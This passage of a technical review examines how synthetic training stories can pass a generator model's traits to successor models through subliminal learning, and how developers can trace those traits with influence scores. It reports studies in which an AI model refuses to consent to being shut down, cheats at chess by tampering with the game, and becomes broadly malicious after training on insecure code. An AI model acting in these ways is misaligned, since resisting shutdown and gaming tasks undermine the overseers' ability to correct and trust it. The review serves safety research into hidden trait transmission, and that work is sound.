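A smaller example with two generators and invented numbers shows why rotation matters. In the first version, the successor brings up A's bees in 40% of conversations and B's crows in 20%. In the second, it brings up A's crows in 30% and B's bees in 30%. A's marker averages 35% and B's 25%, a difference of 10 points between the generators. Bees also average 10 points more than crows. Anyone who ran only the first version would have put the difference between the generators at 20 points.

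Rotation does not remove every effect of the markers. In the university experiment, which swapped the animals, the gap between elite and other characters in richly narrated stories was 28 points with otters and octopuses but 3 with dolphins and elephants. A developer should therefore repeat the test with several sets of markers, perhaps including habits unrelated to animals.

Each run has the advantage of comparing all the generators inside one model. If a run happens to make the successor unusually receptive to stories, every marker's rate should rise. But the markers compete. The helpful characters' marker appeared about 50% of the time when the other marker belonged to a dismissive character and about 30% when it belonged to a help-seeker, so a generator's rate depends on which other stories are in the training data. The ranking might change if the developer replaced C with another writer.

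A marker might also disappear in a real training pipeline. The chat models in *Story Imprinting* were already finished assistants and had no further training after the stories, whereas Anthropic trains on stories before post-training. Simple habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with chat data, but transfer was much weaker when they trained a base model on a mixture resembling pretraining text.

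Even the earlier finding that 100 harmful stories among 6,000 can change GPT-4.1 depends on the test. The effect almost vanished when the researchers replaced open-ended conversations with fixed messages that offered a clear choice between a safe and an unsafe option. With 2,000 harmful stories, the model chose the unsafe option after an insult in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the scenario. A trial of generators would need enough marked stories to produce a measurable rate, and more than one test for the marker.

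### Marks that leave the plot alone

Developers can also mark a generator's text without giving its characters strange habits. A watermark makes a model slightly favour certain words according to a secret key. Readers are unlikely to notice, but someone with the key can detect the pattern statistically. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that training on watermarked text leaves traces in the new model. With access to the model's weights, they could detect watermarked training instructions (p < 0.00001) even when these made up only 5% of the training text.

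*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tests a related mark on student models, some from the same family as a stand-in model and some from a different family. Giving each generator its own key could show which generator's text had left a detectable trace in a successor. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which is more like the bees and crows, puts a random code in a document and pairs it with an odd response, such as a run of emoji or a made-up signature. Because the code is new each time, the model is very unlikely to have learned the same pairing from ordinary text.

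Animal habits have an advantage over watermarks for studying personas, because a habit that appears in unrelated chats shows that the assistant has adopted a character's behavior. A watermark can survive in a successor's choice of words without any change in how the successor behaves.

### Taking in the stories without the writer's traits

The developer asks for the markers, so a successor may learn them without learning the writing model's own traits. If A's bees turn up in 40% of conversations, the successor has learned from A's stories, but it may not have learned any of A's deference. It could also pick up B's dry humour while rarely mentioning B's crows. The experiment with helpful and dismissive characters can't show how often markers and the writer's own traits separate in this way, because the same model wrote both sets of stories.

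A high rate for A could mean only that A writes helpers who sound more like the Assistant. That would be useful to know, since those stories might also teach the intended lesson better. But it would not show whether the successor had taken on A's values, so the developer would still need to score both generators and successors on the traits of interest.

Markers would be most useful for interpreting a generator swap that finds no difference. Suppose the successors trained on A's and B's stories are equally deferential, although A is much more deferential than B. If both successors show their markers strongly, the stories affected them, and either A's extra deference did not transfer or the test missed it. If neither marker appears, the stories may have had too little effect to transfer any trait, and the developer should try a larger corpus before deciding that the choice of writer doesn't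 matter.

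## Traits passed on without being depicted

Anyone who read the stories in *Story Imprinting* could have seen the bees and crows and guessed what the model might pick up. A trait can also pass to a new model through text in which no reader can find it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. If this happens with stories, a developer could read a whole corpus and still miss part of the generator imprint.

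### Numbers from a model that loves owls

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. A program discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers then finetuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the finetuned copy named the owl much more often than the original model did.

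They also trained a control student on numbers that the same model had written without the instruction, to check whether training on any numbers makes a model fonder of owls. Nature published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to a Nature Asia press summary, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. Because the two teachers differed only in the instruction, the gap between those rates is the numerator of a transfer coefficient.

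The effect also appeared when the teachers wrote code or worked through maths problems, and it extended to harmful traits. One teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Its students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

Cloud and colleagues searched the data for hints of the traits, both by eye and with other models, and found none. Tests with different student models give better evidence that the data contained no hints. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano affected students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not students built on Qwen2.5, although a hint about owls should have affected both. Teachers built on GPT-4.1 affected students built on GPT-4o and vice versa, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved model.

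### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the two models need the same origin. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The teacher then acquires its trait through a small change in its weights, from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. On any input, its outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes.

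Training the student to match those outputs changes its weights in the direction that shrinks the gap fastest. With a squared-error measure of the gap and a small step of size η, the change is

student's change = η JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by Δ, entry by entry, and add up the results. The total is η times the squared length of JΔ, which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or in the rare case where JΔ is zero, doesn't move at all. This holds for any input, including inputs that have nothing to do with the trait. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the argument no longer works.

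Small networks that read handwritten digits show the effect without any language. Each has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learns to read digits, and the student learns only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a version of this test in which the student read 75% of digits correctly without having trained on any. A student with different starting weights read 9.5% correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

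The theorem covers only one small step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed the digit experiment through a whole run. On 78% of steps, copying the spare outputs also pushed the student towards reading digits better. The push was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075 between the copying and digit-reading directions (1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated). Final accuracy varied from 26% to 76% between runs, so small pushes can add up, but not reliably.

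### Sentences that keep their meaning

Stories resemble ordinary sentences much more than they resemble lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested sentences whose meaning was fixed in advance. They told GPT-4.1 nano to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes. One copy was also told to love a particular animal. A judge model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words connected with the animal. They then trained new copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases each.

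Students of the teacher instructed to love dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no such instruction. For eagles, the difference was 11.1 points. It was 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the 3.6-point difference for owls could have been due to chance.

Gisler and colleagues then had the animal-loving teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animals, including one that calls dolphins vicious bullies. Students trained on these paraphrases still came to prefer the animal, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant change, so merely training on text about dolphins doesn't explain the effect. A second judge found that the teacher had softened the insult in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases.

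These results come from one model and simple preferences, and the confidence intervals reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs. The results also matter for the experiment in which generator B rewords generator A's stories, because the rewording could add B's hidden traits to the corpus and might remove any hidden signal from A. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that paraphrasing a teacher's text, or shuffling its numbers, destroys the signal.

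Shuffling does not always remove the effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping each number as frequent as it was in the teacher's data. In small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In some models, then, much of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number, not in their order. The equivalent in a story might be how often a writer uses certain common words.

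### Two explanations from June 2026

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* explains the effect through a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it reads. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push a model towards some behaviour. According to the paper, an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, and a student model trained on text written under that instruction learns a similar vector.

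The researchers estimated the teacher's vector as the difference between the teacher's average activations under the cat instruction and under a neutral one. When they cancelled this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference, even though the instruction was still in place. When they added the vector to a model without the instruction, that model's numbers also passed the preference on. They found the student's vector by comparing the student's activations before and after training. Undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the student's new preference.

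This would explain how a student model can learn a love of cats from numbers. The vector makes the teacher model talk about cats, but it also has meaningless side effects, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. A filter removes any mention of cats but leaves those numbers in the training data. If the student has the same internals as the teacher, learning the vector is a good way to predict the numbers, and it also makes the student love cats. In a different model, the cat vector has different side effects, so training on the numbers doesn't favor any particular trait.

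Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, instead blamed the method of training. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is cheaper than adjusting every weight. It leaves each table of original weights W₀ alone and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, and α sets the size of the change. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. Nief and colleagues found that a love of cats passed on best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, and that both effects were weaker at higher and lower ranks. Full finetuning, which adjusts every weight, passed on nothing. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA. If so, a developer who trains on stories by full finetuning would have little reason to worry about it.

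The effect also depended on the surrounding text. A Qwen student trained at rank 32 on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the researchers tested it with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% when they removed the prompt.

### How the explanations held up

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the LoRA claim was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect no longer peaked at a middle rank but was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose.

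Full finetuning also worked with enough data. With 25,800 lists from a cat-lover, a fully finetuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a rank-1 student did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full finetuning and every rank tested produced a strong preference. Repeating a small set of lists many times worked much less well than adding new ones.

Feng and colleagues think the deciding factor is regularisation, meaning anything that discourages a model from fitting its training data in complicated ways. A model with many adjustable weights can memorise a small number of lists. Limiting the rank or adding more lists makes that harder, so the student does better to learn one simple change, such as a love of cats, that makes all the lists a little more likely. In line with this, penalising large weight changes raised the preference from 0% to 78% at rank 128, with only 10,000 lists.

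Half a million lists contain very roughly 25 million tokens, close to the 30 million in Anthropic's later set of stories. A story corpus may therefore be large enough for full finetuning to pass on hidden traits, although a token of fiction may carry more or less of the signal than a token of random numbers.

The steering-vector explanation held up better, but not completely. It included the claim that the effect requires an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Feng and colleagues got the effect without one, using 100,000 different lists and a much larger learning rate. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also reports the effect without one, even under full finetuning. Feng and colleagues also found that in students of low and medium rank, one or two directions of change in the weights carried nearly all of the preference, which fits the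 explanation's central idea.

Its predictions about which traits pass on are less secure. In a test of 16 animals on Qwen2.5 7B, students generally learned to prefer the animals whose vectors steered the model well. The vectors for rabbits and frogs steered it poorly, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals. Feng and colleagues later transmitted preferences for both to the same model, using rank 1 and a tuned learning rate. They counted mentions of the animal in everyday answers instead of asking for a favourite, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

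Skills are harder to explain this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests. They removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at letter counting, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The best single steering vector they found, trained directly on the task, reached only 48.8%. When the count was higher than any in its training, the vector got nothing right, whereas the student got 11.1% right. A vector added at one layer may explain how a student picks up a favourite animal, but not everything a student can learn from a teacher's answers.

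### Separating hidden from visible transfer

The dependence on shared weights suggests a way to tell how a trait passed from a generator to a successor. The developer trains two students on the same stories, one built on the generator's base model and one on an unrelated base. Both can learn from what the stories depict, but only the same-base student should learn much from hidden patterns. Each student also needs a control trained on stories by a copy of the generator without the trait. Subtracting each control's trait score from its student's score gives two gains, and the difference between those gains estimates how much of the trait passed through hidden patterns.

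Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. The Llama model had not named the cat once in 1,000 answers before training, so a little of the preference did transfer.

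The letter-counting skill did not transfer to Nemotron, a model from a different family than the Qwen teacher. After Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron on the teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. It reached 80.9% when they trained it on letter counting directly, so it was able to learn the skill. A developer could run the same check with stories by confirming that a student with a different base model picks up a trait when the stories depict it openly.

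Tang and Yen's Granite students learned harm avoidance from a Qwen teacher, so the teacher's answers to science questions may have contained some visible trace of its caution that any model could learn. According to Feng and colleagues' review of earlier work, preferences generally pass between model families more easily through natural language than through numbers, partly because the wording often retains faint clues that a careful reader can find.

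The comparison is imperfect because traits can also pass between models that don't share a base. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found some transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though it was usually much weaker. With the same Pythia model as teacher and student, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control did, by a median of 35 points. When the two models had different starting weights and read their training data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median rise among them was 0.8 points. But the largest rise in that group was 61 points, so using a different base doesn't rule out substantial transfer.

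Models also differ in how well they pass traits on and how readily they take them up. Among Pythia models saved at various stages of training, some were better teachers than students. Transfer strength between two of these versions was close to the teacher's strength multiplied by the student's, adjusted for how near the versions were to each other. Two students of the same generator could therefore take up its traits to different degrees for reasons unrelated to whether they share its base.

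Using two generators built on different base models helps detect this. The numbers in the invented example below are each student's gain in deference over its own control.

| Generator | Student on base P | Student on base Q |
|---|---|---|
| Built on base P | 24 points | 8 points |
| Built on base Q | 12 points | 4 points |

The student on base P gains three times as much as the other student from both generators, including the one whose base it doesn't share. It learns more from stories in general, and there is no sign that a shared base helps. A developer who saw only the top row might attribute 16 of the 24 points to hidden transfer. If the bottom-right figure were 12 instead of 4, each generator would have relatively more effect on the student that shares its base, as we would expect from hidden transfer.

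Outsiders often can't run this test, because they don't have the base models of commercial generators or know which models share an origin. The developer does know, and can lower the risk by choosing a generator with an unrelated base. The successor could still pick up traits that the stories depict.

### When one trait turns into another

A test for the teacher's own trait can miss what the student has learned, as in the earlier case of emerald and green. Zhao and Zhong call their grid of teacher traits and student answers a trait-transfer matrix. The entry for teacher trait z and student trait z′ is

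SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)]

where p is the probability that the student gives z′ as its answer, before or after training. A positive entry means that the answer became more likely. The entries on the diagonal, where z and z′ are the same, are the ones that ordinary experiments report.

Most of the effects on traits other than the teacher's are not random. Zhao and Zhong sorted their colours, animals and cities into groups, such as shades of red or parts of the world. In all 30 settings they tried, which included several models and kinds of output, traits passed more strongly to other traits in the same group than to traits outside it. In 508 of 900 cases, another trait in the teacher's group gained more than the teacher's own trait did.

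One teacher preferred vermilion. Its student was only about 1.2 times as likely as a control student to answer "vermilion", but about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet" and over 50,000 times as likely to answer "red", though both of those answers started with very low probabilities. Testing only for vermilion would have suggested that almost nothing had passed on.

The effects specific to each teacher also took time to appear. Early in training on colours, nearly every student moved away from blue, the model's usual favourite, whichever colour its teacher preferred. A small trial that stops early might show only this general shift and miss the part that depends on the generator.

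Steering vectors partly predict the matrix. Zhao and Zhong added each teacher's vector to an untrained model and measured how much more likely each answer became. These changes correlated with the actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81 in their main experiments. A developer with access to the generator's internals could use this method to decide which successor traits to test, without training a student for each one. But the vectors came from models that shared a base with their students, so the prediction may not hold for a successor built on another base.

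### Whole personas and long fiction

Nearly all the evidence concerns a trait that researchers added on purpose, usually by instructing a model to love something. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that traits a model develops naturally may pass on differently. A commercial generator's warmth or caution comes from long training and may be spread through the network in a way that the effect of a brief instruction is not. But if the steering-vector explanation is right, traits with a clear direction in the activations, such as calmness and sarcasm, should pass on easily.

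More complicated behaviour can also be passed on. Dubiński and colleagues steered a model to cheat by tampering with the game when it played chess. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain much more information than the text alone, and stories give a successor only the text. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students given its probabilities for about 90,000 lists learned to do this 23.5% of the time. A student given only the lists did it 8.5% of the time after training on 4.5 million of them.

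The format of the training data also matters. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning vanished when they removed the markers that divide a chat into turns, and stories used in midtraining usually have no such markers. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found subliminal learning in base models with no chat training, so plain documents could still pass on traits.

A trait may also be present without showing in behaviour. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers passed a trait down ten generations of students. Measured internally, the trait weakened sharply in the first generation and then slowly. With no system prompt, the tenth generation never showed it in its answers. Post-training on chats might bring out or remove a trait that a successor had picked up from stories, but there is little evidence either way.

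Traits passed on without being depicted are harder to isolate in fiction than in lists of numbers, because a filter can remove every mention of owls from a list but not every sign of patience or deference from a story about people dealing with each other. The effect of any traits the generator's persona passes on this way will therefore be mixed with the effect of what the story depicts. Zhao and Zhong leave free-form text to future work, and *Story Imprinting* tested only traits that its stories depicted or implied.

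Gisler and colleagues' method offers a way around this. Two copies of a model, one trained to be unusually deferential, could each reword the same long human stories, with judges checking every scene for changes of meaning. The plot and the characters' conduct would then be the same in both versions. If a successor built on the same base model became more deferential after training on the deferential copy's version, and a successor built on a different base did not, that would be good evidence of hidden transfer through fiction. If both successors became more deferential, the judges had probably missed something in the wording.

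## Tracing a trait to particular training documents

A generator swap compares whole corpora. It may show that A's stories made a successor more deferential than B's would have, but not which of several thousand stories were responsible. Training-data attribution tries to identify those stories without a new training run for each one. It gives each document a score that estimates how the model's behaviour would change if that document had counted for slightly less in training.

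### How much one document counts

The best-known scoring method is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers took up in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it as

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a document, θ is the model's trained weights, f measures the behaviour of interest, and L is the loss, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. The gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. Training on a document moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on that document. If that direction also raises f, the document's influence is positive.

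H is the curvature of the average loss over all the training data. One document can move the weights much further where the curvature is low than where it is high, because the rest of the data constrains them less there. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this. Removing one document z from the N training documents should change f by about −I(z)/N.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight θ, which is its level of deference, and trains on four stories whose characters score 80, 80, 50 and 50 for deference. The loss on a story with score x is ½(θ − x)², so training settles on the average, 65. For one of the 80-point stories, the gradient of the loss is 65 − 80 = −15. The curvature is 1, and the gradient of f is also 1 because f is θ. The story's influence is therefore 15, and removing it should lower deference by 15/4, or 3.75 points.

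Retraining on the other three stories gives an average of 60, a fall of 5 points. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because the formula assumes the removed story is a tiny share of the training data, such as one story in ten thousand, and here it is one in four.

### From one weight to billions

In a model with billions of weights, H has billions of rows and columns, which makes it far too large to invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller tables. This let them compute influences in a model with 52 billion weights, while the largest model in earlier attempts had 300 million.

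In one example, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential passage found was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, asks why its crew can't stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages, including one about bishops in the American colonies, only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the assistant's answer.

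The Hal scene does not explain the answer by itself. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training text and found that influence was usually spread over many passages. They also computed the influence scores on the pretrained model, but the answer came from a fine-tuned assistant.

Some newer methods, such as MAGIC and SOURCE, use information from the training process, not just the finished model. In their paper on *Bergson*, a free software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared these two methods with EK-FAC and TrackStar, which use only the finished model. They retrained GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times on different subsets of the data and checked how well each method had predicted the resulting changes.

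| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step, traced backwards | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the training run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model, with approximate curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

To use MAGIC, the developer has to rerun training and save its intermediate states, so outsiders can't use it if they have only the finished model. The methods that take less compute remain common for large collections, and *dattri-LLM* (2026), another recent library, also includes EK-FAC.

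MAGIC loses accuracy over long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed, leaving 44.7% of the scores unusable. Capping the numbers prevented the overflow, but the scores then had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the results of retraining. Over windows of 100 steps in a slightly larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

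A story stage might fit inside such a window, because 30 million tokens of stories take about 114 steps with batches of 512 passages of 512 tokens each. The scores would then describe the model at the end of the story stage, before post-training.

### Giving a trait a gradient

The formula works only if f changes smoothly as the weights change. A judge's verdict that a reply is "deferential" has no gradient, so the developer needs a substitute that has one.

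The simplest is the probability of particular answers. For a set of questions, the developer writes a deferential answer and a defiant one, matched in topic and length, and defines

f = log p(deferential answer) − log p(defiant answer)

Without the subtraction, the top-ranked stories might be ones that make any answer on the topic more likely. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with grammar. The study ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence, then by that influence minus their influence on an incorrect version. For two of four grammatical patterns, ranking by the correct sentence alone did not bring up enough of the relevant training text.

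Another option is to keep the judge and have it score several of the model's replies to each prompt for the trait. The function f then gives more weight to the log-probability of higher-scoring replies. Quirke and colleagues describe how researchers used this method to trace emergent misalignment, the broad malice that can follow training on insecure code or other narrowly harmful replies. Removing the data this method identified reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text.

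A third approach uses the network's activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference between the average activations of two groups of replies, in practice those that show a trait and those that don't. If v is this vector and a(x) the activations on a test prompt x, then f = v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) puts this f into the influence formula.

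They also show that a much cheaper score is a rough approximation of theirs. It comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, and is called the projection difference:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

In this expression, y is the reply in the training data and y′ is what the model would have written itself. For a story, x could be the opening and y the rest. A story about a very deferential AI would score near zero if the model would have continued the opening just as deferentially. That score makes sense because the model has little to learn from the story.

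Concept Influence took Kowal and colleagues 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to prepare the inverse curvature. The projection difference took 142 seconds, or 57 when it also left out y′. They tested the rankings on four datasets, each half harmful and half benign, by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining. Filtering with Concept Influence reduced a trait they call "evil" the most. The fastest method sometimes failed completely on a dataset of wrong answers to maths problems, whose text has little obvious connection to evil.

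### Tracing a malicious persona to the web

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues applied the idea of trait directions to pretraining text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained comparison copies on good advice. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, to find features that were more active in the models trained on harmful advice.

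To learn which features mattered, the researchers strengthened each candidate separately in models trained on good advice. Strengthening about a fifth of them made the models malicious. The feature with the strongest effect was in Gemma 3 27B and is normally active when a user requests an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training.

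The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues instead used a million web documents from the Common Crawl part of Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection, with equal numbers from 24 topics. They ranked the documents by how strongly each activated 23 of the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts. Many came from blogs and fan sites.

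This method finds documents that activate a feature in the trained model, but it does not estimate their influence. Vetter and colleagues warn that the result is correlational, since those documents may not have helped create the feature. They also don't know whether any of the four models were trained on them. Adding or removing such documents during pretraining would be a direct test, but it required more computing power than they had.

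The researchers tested whether the documents could make a finished model malicious. For three of the features, GPT-4o mini cleaned up the human text while keeping its content and tone, and a model wrote a matching prompt for each document. Models trained on these pairs gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and the model that reached 4.6% was also incoherent 32% of the time. GPT-4o mini then used the same documents only as inspiration for new prompts and replies. Training Gemma 3 on these produced 10.4% misaligned answers and less than 10% incoherent ones. Training on new prompts and replies inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers, so the subject matter contributed too.

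The human text may have failed because web prose is too unlike a chat reply, or because models learn more easily from machine phrasing. Vetter and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. They used only one model as the writer, so the experiment doesn't show how another model would have written the same villains.

### From a document to its writer

An influence score covers everything in a document, including the outline, so a story by generator A can have a high influence on deference even if A did not pass on its own deference. The developer may have asked for a story in which a ship's computer gives way to its captain, and generator B's version of that story might have had just as much influence.

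A developer can reasonably start by totalling the influence scores of each generator's stories, or averaging them if the generators wrote different numbers of stories. This does not solve the problem, but totals are more reproducible than individual scores. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found that rankings of single passages barely correlated between training runs with different random seeds or settings (0.09 at most), while the patterns for whole types of document repeated. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, studied models that make predictions from tables of data and found single-item rankings much more stable, with a correlation of 0.85. Grouping the items by how a program had generated them still raised the correlation to 0.91.

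However, a group of documents can have a large effect even if its average score is near zero. In *MathaMAGICal*, worked examples of arithmetic averaged near zero because strongly helpful and strongly harmful ones cancelled out. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same number of passages at random. A generator with a total score near zero could likewise matter a great deal.

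Totals also require a record of which model wrote each story. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) points out that the effect of a synthetic item on a model is hard to interpret without knowing how the item was produced. If the record is lost, inferring the writer from the text is unreliable. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier was 98.7% accurate at identifying which model wrote passages about financial risk, but its accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. A developer who has one model revise another's drafts should record both models.

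It is better to compare two writers' versions of the same outline. For each outline, the developer would compute the influence of writer A's version and subtract the influence of writer B's. This is a proposed design, not a reported experiment, and the scores below are invented.

| Outline | A's version | B's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's computer gives way to its captain | 9 | 8 | 1 |
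| A hospital scheduler accepts a correction | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| An office assistant fixes a spreadsheet | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 3 |

B would have supplied 9 of A's total of 12. The ship's computer story has the highest score, but B's version is nearly as influential, so the hospital scheduler story is a better place to look for A's own contribution.

The differences also connect to the generator imprint. Replacing B's version of one story with A's should change f by about the difference in influence divided by the number of training documents. Summing these changes over all the outlines gives an estimate of S_A − S_B, the gap between the two successors, provided f is the trait score or closely tracks it. Researchers can then check the estimate with a generator swap.

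Both versions should be scored on the same saved model, ideally one from just before the story stage. A model already trained on A's version usually predicts it better, which shrinks that version's gradient and makes the comparison unfair. Story length can also affect the comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled all gradients to the same size, which seems to have pushed fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." up the rankings. Rescaling could similarly favour whichever generator writes shorter stories, but without it, longer stories might dominate.

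### Where the scores mislead

A highly ranked document may not show the trait. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a certain property from the training text, confirmed that the model no longer learned the property, and checked whether those sentences would have scored highly. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the property. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a simple keyword search found them every time. For facts about two things, such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two.

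Some of these results were still relevant, since a sentence about a boy who hurt "his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Similarly, a ranking of stories for deference might include some about captains and crews in which nobody defers. Reading the top stories would not show whether they had taught the model to defer or only taught it about captains and crews.

Near-duplicate stories cause a different problem. If a generator writes almost the same story a hundred times, each copy may seem unimportant because the other 99 would have had the same effect. In the toy model, removing one of the two 80-point stories lowers deference by 5 points, but removing both lowers it by 15, more than twice as much. Starting from the two 50-point stories, adding either 80-point story raises deference by 10 points, but adding both raises it by only 15.

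Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of documents in a group:

change in f ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) Σᵢⱼ uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ

The vector uᵢ is H⁻¹∇L for document i, the direction in which removing the document would move the weights, and H_f is the curvature of f. The first sum is the ordinary total. The second is usually positive when two documents have similar effects on f and negative when their effects are opposite. In tests with small models and groups of similar examples, the correction raised the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. It would not help in the toy model, where f is linear and H_f is zero, because the error there comes from how the weights move.

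Heo and colleagues used ordinary influence scores to choose 5% of a training set for Llama 3.1 8B. The model then averaged 57.3 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 when the 5% was chosen at random. Correcting the scores for redundancy raised the average to 66.9.

Scores also depend on when in training one computes them. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. Early on, an example of a dog helped the network learn about sparrows, because it was still learning to tell animals from plants. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made learning about sparrows harder. A story could similarly help a model distinguish obedient machines from rebellious ones at first, then make it harder for the model to distinguish deferring from merely giving up.

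Traits that the stories never depict are hardest to trace. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) used attribution to search for the parts of number lists that had passed on a favourite animal. Training a Qwen model on only the 10% of tokens with the highest EK-FAC scores made it prefer dogs as strongly as training on the full data did. Ranking whole lists instead of tokens worked less well. It gave a weak signal in a Llama model and almost none in an OLMo model, except for dogs. Even in the Qwen model, the method was less successful with elephants than with dogs, and the researchers could not explain why.

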